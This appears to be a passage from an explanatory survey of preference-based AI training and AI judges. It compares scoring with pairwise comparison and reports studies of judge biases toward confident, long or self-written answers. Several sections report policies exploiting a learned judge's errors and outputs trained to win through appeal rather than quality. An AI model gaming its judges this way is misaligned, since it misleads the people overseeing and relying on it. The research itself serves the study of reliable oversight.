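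Their proof applies to the average of all the policies during training, not the last one. If a policy mostly gives A, C wins against it, so training moves it towards C, and then B wins. In another test, the researchers gave a simulated four-legged robot preferences in which each direction lost to the one just ahead of it. The robot kept circling, which matched the equilibrium only on average. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also identifies a possible instability in simple self-play and describes a version that corrects it. In Munos and colleagues' method, the policy competes with a blend of its current and original versions. They proved that this converges, at least in a simplified setting.

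Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots this way in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, using a small preference model as the judge. One chatbot's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4-Turbo rose by over 11 percentage points to 28.5%. This shows that self-play can work for language models, but not that the improvement came from handling circular preferences better.

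### Win rates within a group

Developers now often use a simple form of self-play. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and a judge, usually another AI system, compares them with one another. Each answer's win rate is its reward, and training makes the answers with above-average win rates more likely.

Suppose A, B and C form a circle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and all three beat D. Then A, B and C each win two of their three comparisons, for a win rate of 67%, and D wins none. The average win rate is 50%, so despite the circle, training favours A, B and C equally and moves the policy away from D.

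The judge may be a model trained for this purpose, often called a generative reward model. Unlike the reward models in earlier experiments, it reads two answers together. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (NVIDIA, 2025) cites evidence that such judges generalise better than Bradley-Terry reward models and are harder for a policy to exploit.

The main drawback is the number of comparisons, since a group of 16 answers has 120 pairs. NVIDIA compared all pairs when it trained *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) instead describes arranging 16 answers in a ring and comparing each with its neighbours, which takes 16 comparisons. Each answer is shown first once and second once, so any preference for one position cancels out.

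For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA replaced such a ring with comparisons against one fixed answer from another company's model. The policy no longer plays against itself, and the choice of opponent can affect the outcome. When Xu and colleagues ranked chatbots by win rate against a fixed opponent, the ranking depended on which opponent they used.

### Travel plans and research ideas

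In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that scores become less useful as a policy improves. They trained an AI agent to plan trips and write research reports. When an AI judge scored the agent's attempts one at a time, the scores bunched together in a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9. Scores for the same attempt varied about as much when the judge scored it again as scores varied between attempts. Common training methods divide by the spread of scores in the group, which magnifies this noise.

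To avoid comparing every pair of attempts, the researchers tried knockout tournaments. The judge first compares every attempt with one reference attempt by the same agent. These results determine the draw, so that the strongest attempts don't meet in the first round. With eight attempts, this takes 14 comparisons instead of 28. With this training, the agent's travel plans beat those of leading commercial models 32.5% of the time, compared with 32.9% when it was trained using all pairs and 27.8% when it was trained using only the comparisons with the reference attempt.

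With 16 attempts per prompt, training on comparisons raised the win rate for travel plans to 41.8%. Agents trained on scores started at 16.4% and ended at 16.4% and 17.2%. On research reports, the win rates were 64.3% with comparisons and 25.2% with scores.

The judge that compared attempts saw the agent's reasoning and tool use, while the judge that scored them saw only the final answer, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from using comparisons instead of scores. One of the two AI models that evaluated the finished agents had also been the judge during training. Still, people agreed with the AI evaluations 74% of the time, so the improvement is probably real.

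Research ideas are even harder to score. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to pick the more cited of two papers from the same field and period, using about 720,000 pairs. Its accuracy on new pairs rose from 58% to 77%. A second model then read a paper and proposed a group of follow-up ideas. The judge compared these ideas with one another, and each idea's win rate served as its reward.

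After this training, a panel of three AI models preferred the second model's ideas to those of its untrained version in 81.5% of cases. When the judge used in training had not learned from citations, the figure was 73%, so most of the improvement did not depend on the citation data. The researchers did not carry out any of the ideas, so it is unclear whether the model learned to propose better research or only research that sounds better to other AI models.

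### Crediting individual actions

A win rate for a whole attempt doesn't show which steps affected the outcome. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) extends the method to individual actions, mostly in simulated tasks such as landing a spacecraft.

The policy makes eight runs from the same starting point. At a given moment, the judge compares the runs that are still going, looking only at what happens from that moment to the end. The action that a run takes at that moment gets this credit:

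credit = (comparisons won − comparisons lost) / number of other runs still going

If a run beats five others, ties with one and loses to one, its action gets a credit of (5 − 1) / 7 = 0.57. Training makes actions with positive credit more likely and those with negative credit less likely.

Yu proves that, on average, this is a standard reinforcement learning update that replaces the total reward still to come with how often that total would beat the totals of other runs at the same moment. Moments that few runs reach count for less. If actions always have the same results, the best policy is stable, because training reverses any small move towards a worse action. However, in 3.2% of 200,000 random examples, the chance of choosing a best action could fall for a while.

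Partway through a landing, some runs are already in better positions than others, so an action may get credit for a win that earlier actions caused. Yu therefore trains a second model, called a critic, on the same comparisons. The critic predicts the winner from the two positions alone, and the algorithm subtracts the expected result from the actual one. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, so if the critic gives a run an 80% chance of winning, the expected result is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. After the subtraction, a win counts as 0.4 and a loss as −1.6. This reduces noise without changing the average update.

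The verdicts still matter when training uses a critic. When Yu let a learned model assign credit by itself, the policy improved quickly for about 1.2 million steps, then got steadily worse because it had learned to exploit the model's errors.

### Where numerical rewards did better

In most experiments, a program made the comparisons using hidden rewards, as in some of the 2017 experiments. The table shows average final rewards over ten training runs. HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner, Hopper has one leg, and LunarLander is the spacecraft.

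| Training signal | HalfCheetah | Hopper | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical rewards, with a critic | 4,488 | 1,761 | 235 |
| Numerical rewards, no critic | 1,622 | 1,914 | 252 |
| Comparisons, no critic | 1,481 | 1,881 | 262 |
| Comparisons, with a critic | 2,196 | 2,114 | 258 |
| Reward model trained on the same comparisons | 2,371 | 1,827 | 205 |

The LunarLander figure for numerical rewards with a critic comes from a longer period of training than the others.

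On HalfCheetah, numerical rewards with a critic scored 4,488, about three times the 1,481 that comparisons scored without one. Most of the gap seems to come from the critic rather than from comparisons leaving out the size of the rewards. Numerical rewards without a critic scored only 1,622, which is not significantly different from 1,481. However, a critic can learn more from numbers than from comparisons, since the best result from comparisons was only about half of 4,488.

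Training directly on comparisons worked well on LunarLander, where the reward model did worst. The reward model could reproduce only about 70% of the comparisons it was trained on there, compared with 99% on HalfCheetah.

Comparing all the runs every tenth step worked as well as comparing them at every step, at least without a critic, and took about 10% of the comparisons. Comparing each run with just one other at every step worked less well on HalfCheetah, although it used more comparisons than comparing all the runs every tenth step.

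### Rare large losses

Win rates can favour the wrong action when luck is involved. In Yu's example, a safe action always earns 0. A risky action earns 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise, so its average is:

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1

The safe action is better on average, but the risky action wins 90% of the comparisons between them. This gives the risky action a credit of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so training moves towards it. The credit would be the same if the loss were 2,000 instead of 20.

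In a test with a similar choice, none of Yu's 20 training runs ended up with the action that was better on average. Keeping numerical rewards doesn't always solve the problem, since all 20 runs also failed with a common method that divides each reward by the spread of rewards within the group. Without that division, all 20 succeeded.

Whitfill and Slocum showed that comparisons can hide an important difference on one prompt behind small differences on others. The same can happen with the possible outcomes of a single action. A coding assistant might work slightly faster than its rivals nine times out of ten and delete the customer's data the tenth time. It would win most comparisons, and every verdict would be correct, so neither a better judge nor more comparisons of this kind would help.

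This is also an objection to Christiano's view that the equilibrium is fine for most purposes even if the comparisons leave out how strong the preferences are. The risky action meets his condition because the safe action does not reliably outperform it.

Comparing several outcomes at once might help. A judge who saw ten results of the risky action next to ten results of the safe one would have a 65% chance of seeing at least one large loss. The judge would need to see many more results to have the same chance of seeing a rarer disaster.

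### Which mistakes matter

Yu also tested how much the judge's mistakes matter by reversing about 25% of the verdicts on LunarLander. With no reversals, the policy without a critic scored 262. It scored 258 when the reversals were mostly in close comparisons, but only 70 when they were spread at random across all comparisons.

Mistakes in close comparisons do little harm because the two runs were almost equally good. Clear comparisons keep almost their full weight and still move the policy in the right direction. Random mistakes, however, affect clear comparisons too. If a quarter of all verdicts are wrong, a run that should win every comparison wins 75% and loses 25%, so its average credit falls from 1 to 0.5. This halves the signal, while the noise in each verdict stays the same.

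A bias towards whichever run the judge sees first also did little harm, with a score of 250. If the order is random, this bias helps good and bad actions equally. A bias towards some feature of the runs themselves would not cancel out.

The critic made up for the random mistakes on LunarLander, where the policy scored 259. A reward model can also average out random mistakes. When Swamy and colleagues reversed verdicts at random, their method did noticeably worse than a reward model on some tasks.

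### An AI judge for the lunar lander

Yu then replaced the program with two AI judges, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They read descriptions of what the lander did from a given moment onwards. They either scored each description from 0 to 10 or picked the better of two, and Yu checked their answers against the hidden rewards.

| Judge | Accuracy when scoring | Accuracy when comparing |
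|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 65.2% |
| Flash | 55.3% | 66.0% |

Both judges did better when comparing descriptions than when scoring them, and the gap was larger for Flash, the stronger judge. Much of the gap comes from ties. About half of the pairs got equal scores, which Yu counted as half right, and Flash gave 731 of the 2,046 descriptions a 9. When the scores differed, the better description had the higher score about 61 to 63% of the time. A finer scale might have closed some of the gap, although the pairs with different scores were probably easier to judge.

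The hidden reward partly explains the low accuracy. Both judges did poorly when one lander had come to rest and the other had run out of time. In 76% of those timeouts, the lander was standing still on both legs with its engines firing slightly, so it did not receive the landing bonus. The judges' instructions did not mention that firing the engines would prevent the bonus.

In the last experiment, Yu also required the lander to finish on the left half of the pad. The hand-written reward did not include this requirement, but the instructions for the judge, Flash-Lite, did. Before training, the judge chose a landing on the left over one on the right 98% of the time.

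At first, the lander crashed in every episode, so the judge mostly had to compare one crash with another. The descriptions also left out the lander's speed and whether its legs had touched the ground. After Yu added these details, the policies in all five training runs learned the requirement. When the lander didn't crash, it finished on the left 99% of the time, compared with 52% for policies trained on the hand-written reward.

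But only 27% of episodes ended in a landing, while 30% ended in a crash and 43% ran out of time. With perfect comparisons, 92% ended in a landing. Even with the better descriptions, the judge did little better than chance when two crashes were about equally bad. Mistakes in close comparisons do little harm when there are plenty of clear comparisons to learn from, but there were few clear ones early in training, when nearly every run ended in a crash.

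## Comparing and scoring the output of language models

Yu's AI judges were more accurate when they compared two descriptions of a landing than when they scored each one. This might not hold for chatbot answers, which vary in tone, length and layout as well as in quality, and any of these can sway a judge. Researchers have tried both formats on chatbot answers, with people and with AI systems as judges.

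### People who score and compare the same answers

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people score single answers by Alpaca, a small early chatbot, from 1 to 7. Separately, people compared two answers to the same prompt and could call them equal. The researchers then checked whether the answer with the higher score also won the comparison. They repeated the process with an AI judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo.

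| Result of scoring and comparing | People, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 42,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Bansal and colleagues report that people's scores and comparisons disagreed in about 60% of pairs, but most of these disagreements came from ties. For example, two answers might both get a 6 even though people prefer one in a direct comparison. In about one pair in seven, scores favored one answer and comparisons favored the other. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same answer about two-thirds of the time.

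People also disagreed when they used the same format. One person's comparison matched the majority view of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when just one side called a tie. So some of the mismatch between formats is probably ordinary disagreement between people.

Whether people compare or score answers may also change what they pay attention to. In one pair, people who compared the answers liked the denser one and found the other dull, while people who scored them marked the denser one down for not following the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, with denser answers getting higher scores, so it isn't clear which format favours detail.

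The test format also affected which training data looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers by Alpaca. People then judged the chosen answers against those of an older OpenAI model. When they compared the answers, Alpaca's win rate rose from 33.9% to 45.1% with the reward model trained on comparisons, and to 39.2% with the one trained on scores. When they scored the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5 percentage points, so the advantage of comparisons disappeared. Researchers usually report win rates from comparisons, which may favor systems that also learned from comparisons.

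### Eight people and some captions

In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight people answered ten questions in each of three formats: scoring how well a caption described a photo, choosing which of two photos had the better-fitting caption, and choosing between two captions for the same photo.

To measure agreement, the researchers converted each person's scores into comparisons and left out the ties. Two participants agreed on 85% of these converted comparisons, 95% of the direct comparisons between photos, and 90% of the direct comparisons between captions for the same photo.

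But the real comparisons were often easy. In earlier ratings on a five-point scale, the captions differed by an average of 2.57 points when they were for different photos and 1.16 points when they were for the same photo. The converted comparisons included any two captions that a participant had scored differently, even by one point. With so few participants, one person can also change the result, and every disagreement about different photos involved the same participant.

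Comparing saved little time. Participants took about 9.5 seconds to compare and 10.2 seconds to score, and half of them took longer to choose between two captions for one photo than to score. Minni and colleagues point out that comparing requires reading twice as much.

They also trained one model on scores and another on the same number of comparisons, which they had computed from average scores. The model trained on comparisons ranked new captions almost as well, with a rank correlation of 0.80 against 0.81. This shows that a model loses little when it learns only which caption scored higher. It doesn't show that people give better data when they compare captions themselves.

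### Training reward models on matched data

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, ran a larger test at NVIDIA that collected both scores and comparisons for the same answers. Paid judges saw a prompt and two answers. They first scored each answer on a five-point scale for five qualities, including helpfulness. Then they said which answer was slightly better, better or much better, and explained why. They couldn't call a tie, but they could reject both answers as too bad to compare.

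Three to five people judged most pairs. The researchers averaged the three most similar verdicts and dropped pairs on which people disagreed widely or had no clear preference overall. This left 7,118 pairs.

The researchers trained reward models on the scores, the comparisons, or both. They tested these models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must score the better of two answers higher.

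| Training data | RewardBench result |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by preference strength | 92.7 |
| Scores first, then comparisons, winner only | 92.7 |
| Scores first, then comparisons, weighted by strength | 93.7 |

Weighting by strength means a "much better" verdict counts three times as much in training as a "slightly better" one. Comparisons did about as well as scores with this weighting and worse without it, which fits Whitfill and Slocum's argument that training loses useful information when it discards preference strength.

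Combining the two formats worked best, but only when the comparisons included the strength of each preference. Pushing the combined model further in the direction that the comparisons had already moved it raised its score to 94.1, then the highest of more than 140 reward models on the public leaderboard.

Comparisons may have added information because they were finer than the five-point scale. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, the judges still preferred one of them overall in 45.5% of cases. A scale with more points might have recorded some of the same differences.

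The experiment tests whether scores or comparisons are more useful for training, and the choice made little difference as long as the comparisons included how strong each preference was. It can't show whether people judge better when they see two answers together, because the judges could see both answers even when scoring them.

### Differences that an AI judge's scores hide

AI judges often give two answers the same score even when they can tell which is better. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score chatbot answers from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so many answers tied. It also compared 7,000 pairs of these answers directly, and Landesberg checked both the scores and the comparisons against reference scores that came with the data.

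| | Scoring | Comparing |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Picked the better answer, leaving out ties | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Share of the possible improvement achieved | 21.1% | 61.2% |

The last row measures how much the judge would help someone who wants the better answer in each pair. Picking at random would score 0%, and always picking the better answer would score 100%. Both reported figures are somewhat too high because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer.

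GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 3,662 pairs where the reference scores differed. When it compared the answers in those pairs, it nearly always chose a winner, and it was right 78.5% of the time. It could therefore detect many differences that its scores did not show.

Landesberg did not find this benefit when AI judges picked the best of four answers. Comparing all six pairs of answers did worse than scoring the four answers, once the amount of text the judges had to process was taken into account.

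Other researchers have found that AI judges do better with comparisons. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) cites such results for essays, and *Who can we trust?* (2026) cites evidence that comparisons tend to be more stable and closer to human judgement. Wang and colleagues found the opposite when they trained models to read two answers and name the better one. The best of these models got 90.0 on RewardBench, lower than any of the reward models that scored answers separately. Wang and colleagues suspect that a model has to score both answers internally before it can choose, which makes the task harder to learn.

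### How a confident tone wins comparisons

A judge that notices small differences may also be swayed by irrelevant ones. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four AI judges, two small and two large. Each judge first chose between two chatbot answers. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, long-winded or flattering without changing its facts, and the judge chose again. The table shows how often the losing answer became the winner.

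| Change to the losing answer | Flips when scoring | Flips when comparing |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| More long-winded | 9.3% | 35.2% |
| More flattering | 9.7% | 34.9% |

The flip rate for comparisons ranged from 25.5% to 42.5%, depending on the judge and the change, while for scores it never exceeded 12%. Larger judges were not consistently harder to sway. All four judges date from 2024 and are much weaker than current models, so the exact rates may not apply today.

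A flip isn't always a mistake, because the first verdict may have been wrong, and some people do want a politer answer. The researchers therefore ran a second test with criteria that a program could check. Each prompt had three formatting requirements, such as "exactly 3 paragraphs", and the researchers told the judges to consider only those. When two answers met all the requirements, the judges gave them equal scores 85% to 93% of the time, but when comparing them, called a tie only 2% to 7% of the time. They often picked the more assertive answer instead.

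Rounding is part of the explanation. Suppose two answers are equally good, but a confident tone makes one seem slightly better, so the judge's impressions are 6.0 and 6.2. On a seven-point scale, both get a 6. In a comparison, the confident answer wins, and the record doesn't show how small the difference was. Rounding would also hide a real 0.2-point difference in quality, as it seems to have done with GPT-5's scores.

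Rounding can't explain everything, however. Tripathi and colleagues also paired a correct answer with one that broke one or two formatting requirements. When the worse answer had an ordinary tone, the two large judges usually identified the better answer, whether they compared the two or scored each separately. When the worse answer was made more assertive, accuracy fell sharply for comparisons but hardly changed for scores. One answer in each pair really was better, so the assertive tone must have influenced the judges more when they saw the answers side by side. A judge scoring one answer has to check it against the requirements, while a judge comparing two can look for any difference between them, and tone may be the easiest to see.

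A remedy described in *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park et al., 2024) supports this explanation. The paper also found that comparing answers strengthened AI judges' preference for long and authoritative ones. Having the judges assess each answer separately before comparing the two reduced this bias, and on a standard test the method did better than scoring.

Developers could exploit the bias without improving their systems. Tripathi and colleagues used another model to make the answers of three low-ranked chatbots more assertive. The chatbots then rose sharply in a ranking based on comparisons, but much less in one based on scores. Training might also make a policy's answers more assertive without anyone intending it. When its answers to a prompt are about equally good, a small difference in tone can determine which ones win, and training then makes the winning tone more common.

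### Order and repetition

A judge can also favour an answer because of where it appears. In Wang and colleagues' data, people preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. The second answers had higher helpfulness scores by about the same margin, so this may not be an order effect. Wang and colleagues cite much larger order effects in AI judges.

The usual remedy for order effects is to have the judge compare each pair twice, once in each order. Suppose a judge would prefer answer A 60% of the time if order had no influence, but coming first adds 1 to an answer's score on the Bradley-Terry scale. A then wins 80% of the time when it comes first and 36% when it comes second. The average is 58%, close to the unbiased 60%. Bansal and colleagues used a simpler rule and counted a pair as a tie if GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdict changed with the order.

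Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of comparisons and only helps with biases that depend on position. It doesn't remove a bias toward assertive answers, because changing an answer's position doesn't make it less assertive. Tripathi and colleagues used both orders for every pair, and the judges still changed about 35% of their verdicts.

AI judges also give different verdicts when they repeat a comparison. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. Some of this variation may come from the order of the answers, which Yagubyan shuffled between runs. The answers in each pair were also deliberately similar in quality, with an average gap of less than 0.4 points out of ten when the same judges scored them.

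A judge had to repeat a comparison 11 times on average before its majority verdict had a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict from all 50 repetitions. But a judge that favours confident answers will keep favouring them however often it repeats the comparison.

### Judges that favour their own answers

Developers often use a language model to judge another model's output, and sometimes its own. A model that prefers its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations for 20 models.

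The researchers had each of 20 models answer 100 prompts. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated answers within 0.25 points of each other as equally good. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones by other models, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers counted how often it picked its own answer both times, then subtracted how often it picked a given answer both times when neither answer was its own.

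LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model by the Chinese company Meituan, had the strongest preference for its own answers. It picked them both times in 74.1% of pairs, compared with 43.4% for other models' answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured other models' answers, with 19.3% for its own and 42.2% for theirs. In total, eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant preference.

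A result near zero doesn't always mean that a judge is fair. The small model Llama 3.2 3B had a result near zero, but it almost never picked the same answer when the order was swapped, whoever wrote it, and it did no better than chance on pairs with an obvious winner. Seven of the 20 models failed the study's minimum standard on such pairs. Among the other 13, six clearly favoured their own answers, four clearly favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. Better judges were not reliably less biased.

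These figures depend on GPT-5 and Gemini being right about which answers are equally good, and their scores had a rank correlation of only 0.66. A model may also prefer its own answers because of their style, without recognising them as its own. The effect is much the same for a developer choosing a judge.

Yang and colleagues then had four of the biased models compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. An answer won overall if it won on at least three of the five criteria. The bias fell by 31.5% on average, though LongCat-Flash-Chat's fell by 69.9% and the others' by much less. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first did not reliably help, and sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

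### Choosing a format

Comparing makes a judge more sensitive to small differences, some of which are irrelevant. GPT-5 benefited because its scores had hidden many real differences. The judges in Tripathi and colleagues' experiments did worse because the researchers had added differences that should not have mattered. The larger effect depends on the answers and the judge, so developers would need to test both comparing and scoring on pairs of answers like those they plan to use, including some in which the worse answer has the more appealing style.

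Comparisons are most useful when several answers are good enough and the task is to find the best one, especially without a detailed standard to score against. Scores are better when answers have to meet definite requirements or when both answers in a pair might be unacceptable. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which tests AI judges on students' mathematics solutions, gives marking and educational feedback as examples of work that needs scores. A student who gets half the steps right should get the same partial credit regardless of who else took the test.

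Scores and direct comparisons can also rank whole systems differently. *TrustJudge* (2025) describes cases in which a language model with lower scores beats one with higher scores in direct comparisons. A developer who reports only one format may therefore report a ranking that the other would reverse.

Developers often combine comparisons with written criteria. The AI judge in *PublicAgent* (2025) compares two data analysis reports on four criteria, including factual consistency and completeness, and names an overall winner. A win on a criterion counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) lists a detailed set of criteria and a high-quality reference answer as common additions to a comparison.

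Telling a judge what to consider may not be enough. Tripathi and colleagues told the judges to check every formatting requirement, ignore length and be as objective as possible, but the judges still favoured assertive answers. Yang and colleagues got better results by requiring a separate verdict on each criterion, which makes it harder for one attractive feature to determine the overall judgement. However, a separate verdict on accuracy is useful only if the judge can tell which answer is accurate.

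## What happens when the judge cannot tell which alternative is better

A judge who lacks the knowledge, time or information to tell which of two AI outputs is better will still pick one, probably based on something easy to notice. A car owner choosing between two diagnoses, for example, may go with the mechanic who sounds more confident. How much harm judges' mistakes do depends on whether they tend to favor the same kind of output.

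### Quality and appeal

Call anything that makes an alternative look better without making it better its appeal. A confident tone, a neat layout and extra length can all add appeal. A judge who compares two alternatives then perceives:

perceived difference = difference in quality + difference in appeal + random error

Each difference is the better alternative's value minus the worse one's, so a negative difference in appeal means that the worse alternative is more attractive. The random error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The judge picks the better alternative if the perceived difference is above zero, which gives:

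probability of a correct verdict = Φ(difference in quality + difference in appeal)

Φ is the normal distribution function, the share of the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a given point. Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%. This is Thurstone's model with an added term for appeal.

| | Case one | Case two |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in quality | 0.25 | 1 |
| Difference in appeal | 0 | −1.5 |
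| Sum | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| One judge is right | 60% | 31% |
| The majority of 101 judges is right | about 98% | less than 0.01% |

In the first case, the alternatives are close in quality and equally appealing. A single judge does little better than chance, but the errors are random, so a large panel nearly always picks the better one. A system might also learn a lot from many of these weak judgments.

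In case two, the difference in quality is four times as large, yet the verdicts are much worse. Each judge is more likely to be wrong than right, so adding judges makes a wrong majority verdict almost certain. About 69% of the panel would agree on that verdict, which would make it look convincing.

Comparing two answers removes whatever affects both equally, such as a judge's strictness or a confident tone that both share. But if only one answer sounds confident, its tone still affects the comparison. Tripathi and colleagues found that seeing the answers side by side can even strengthen this effect in AI judges.

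A developer also can't tell which case they are in without information from outside the comparisons. Suppose the alternative that most judges prefer is in fact better by 0.5, and the two are equally appealing. Judges would then prefer it 69% of the time, the same rate at which they prefer the worse alternative in case two. A reward model would learn the same scores from both sets of verdicts.

The cases so far assume that the judge perceives the whole difference in quality, but a judge who doesn't know the subject may perceive only part of it. If the true difference is 1 and the judge perceives a quarter of it, the judge is right 60% of the time when the alternatives are equally appealing. This is case one again, and more judges would help. But this judge is much easier to mislead. If the worse alternative has an advantage in appeal of 0.3, this judge will probably choose it, whereas a judge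 who perceives the whole difference will probably choose the better alternative as long as that advantage is below 1.

### Judges who had never taken calculus

An experiment with university students shows how well uninformed judges can do and why. In *Peer assessment without assessment criteria*, Jones and Alcock (2014) gave first-year mathematics students 15 minutes to explain the properties of an unusual function on one side of a sheet of paper. Three groups then compared pairs of answers and chose the one in each pair that showed better conceptual understanding. The groups were the students themselves, experts (mathematics lecturers and postgraduates), and nine novices (social science postgraduates who had never taken a calculus course).

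| Judges | Correlation with the experts' scores | Scale separation reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.86 (between two groups of experts) | 0.93 and 0.89 |
| Students | 0.77 | 0.73 and 0.86 |
| Novices | 0.64 | 0.97 |

Jones and Alcock had expected the novices to do badly because they could not follow the mathematics. They suspected that the novices were judging by surface features, and used the file size of each scanned page as a rough measure of length. File size had a correlation of 0.45 with both the novices' ranking and the experts'. In interviews, the novices justified their choices only by presentation. One liked an answer's diagrams and structure but admitted, "I don't really understand the maths of it". An expert marked an answer down for falsely saying that the function was continuous everywhere.

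The novices did fairly well because students who understood more also tended to write more and present it better. But those students were writing for experts. If they had known they would be graded by people who judge by length and diagrams, they could have written more and drawn more diagrams without learning any calculus, and the novices' judgments would have become less accurate.

The novices also had the highest reliability of any group by the usual measure, meaning that they agreed with one another very well. They agreed less with people who knew the subject. The software chose pairs adaptively, which tends to inflate reliability, but it did this for every group, and the researchers used the same number of judgements from each. Jones and Inglis later described the non-experts in this study and a similar one as unreliable, although these novices were reliable by this measure.

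Knowing a little of the subject can also mislead judges in the same direction. One student noticed that at least half of the answers claimed the function was continuous everywhere, and worried that people who believed this would mark a correct answer wrong. A shared misconception works like appeal in the model, because an answer that repeats it looks better to everyone who holds it. The software accidentally showed students their own answer next to someone else's 29 times, and they chose their own every time. Some may have wanted to win, but judges also struggle to find fault with an answer that matches everything they believe.

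### Questions that the AI judge gets wrong

AI judges have a similar weakness, and it is easier to measure because researchers can also have the judge answer the question itself. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) collected six language models' answers to 200 questions. Financial professionals wrote 160 of the questions, on business and finance, with full answers. The other 40, on mathematics and reasoning, came from an existing test. Experts marked the models' answers as correct or incorrect.

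Five of the models then acted as judges. Each saw a question with one correct and one incorrect answer and had to pick the correct one. The table shows how well the judges agreed with the experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

| Judge | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered incorrectly | Same, with an expert's answer to consult |
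|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

Every judge did much worse on questions it had itself answered incorrectly, and Phi-4 did no better than chance on them. Agreement rose sharply once the judges could consult a correct answer, so they could recognise the better answer when they knew what to look for. Those questions were probably harder in general, but that can't be the whole explanation.

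Letting the judges consult their own answers did not help on these questions. GPT-4o's agreement with the experts fell from 0.30 to 0.16, and none of the other judges improved. A judge that consults its own wrong answer tends to prefer the alternative that makes the same mistake, like the students who thought the function was continuous.

Exactly one answer in each of these pairs was correct, which made them easier in one way than pairs in training, where both answers may be wrong. The models date from 2024, and current ones would get many more of these questions right. But developers also use current models to judge harder work, and they don't have a much stronger model to judge their best model's output.

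### When the answer key is wrong

Krumdick and colleagues also checked the reference answers GPT-4 had written for the 40 existing questions and found a wrong result or faulty reasoning in 15 of them. Human experts make such mistakes too, which matter more as AI systems get better at the same problems.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics from specialists who had already solved them. The best AI agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 of the final answers right. An analysis of the answers showed that two questions did not fully specify a convention, so more than one answer could be correct. The grading accepts each convention that the agents used.

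Few people could check such answers without help. A typical problem takes a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring specialties considerably longer. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems. For any one answer there may be only a handful of qualified judges, one of whom wrote the reference solution, so hardly anyone else could notice a mistake in it.

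Grading against a reference solution is like a comparison in which the judge always prefers the reference. This works well as long as the reference is much more likely to be right than the system. Once the two are about equally good, a disagreement is weak evidence about which one is wrong, and a policy trained on these verdicts would learn to repeat the errors in the reference solutions.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found that such errors are common. They asked physicists to review answers marked wrong on six widely used physics tests. On the three tests that draw on published exercises and exams, the physicists reviewed 152 cases and found the AI model at fault in only four. The others came from faulty questions, wrong reference solutions, or grading programs that failed to recognise the same formula in a different form. On a harder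 test written by experts, correcting the errors and dropping flawed questions raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol from 47% to 79%.

For four of the six tests, the physicists reviewed only questions the model had failed on every attempt, so they were unlikely to find wrong answers that a grader had accepted. A grader might accept a wrong answer if, for instance, the reference solution contained the same mistake. Such errors would make a system look better than it is.

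Physicists could settle these disputes by redoing a calculation. If a judge prefers a human expert's research plan to a better one from an AI system, there is no calculation to redo, and the mistake may never be discovered.

### Why training makes it worse

The calculus novices did well because nobody had written an answer to please them. Training removes this protection by making a policy produce more of whatever wins comparisons.

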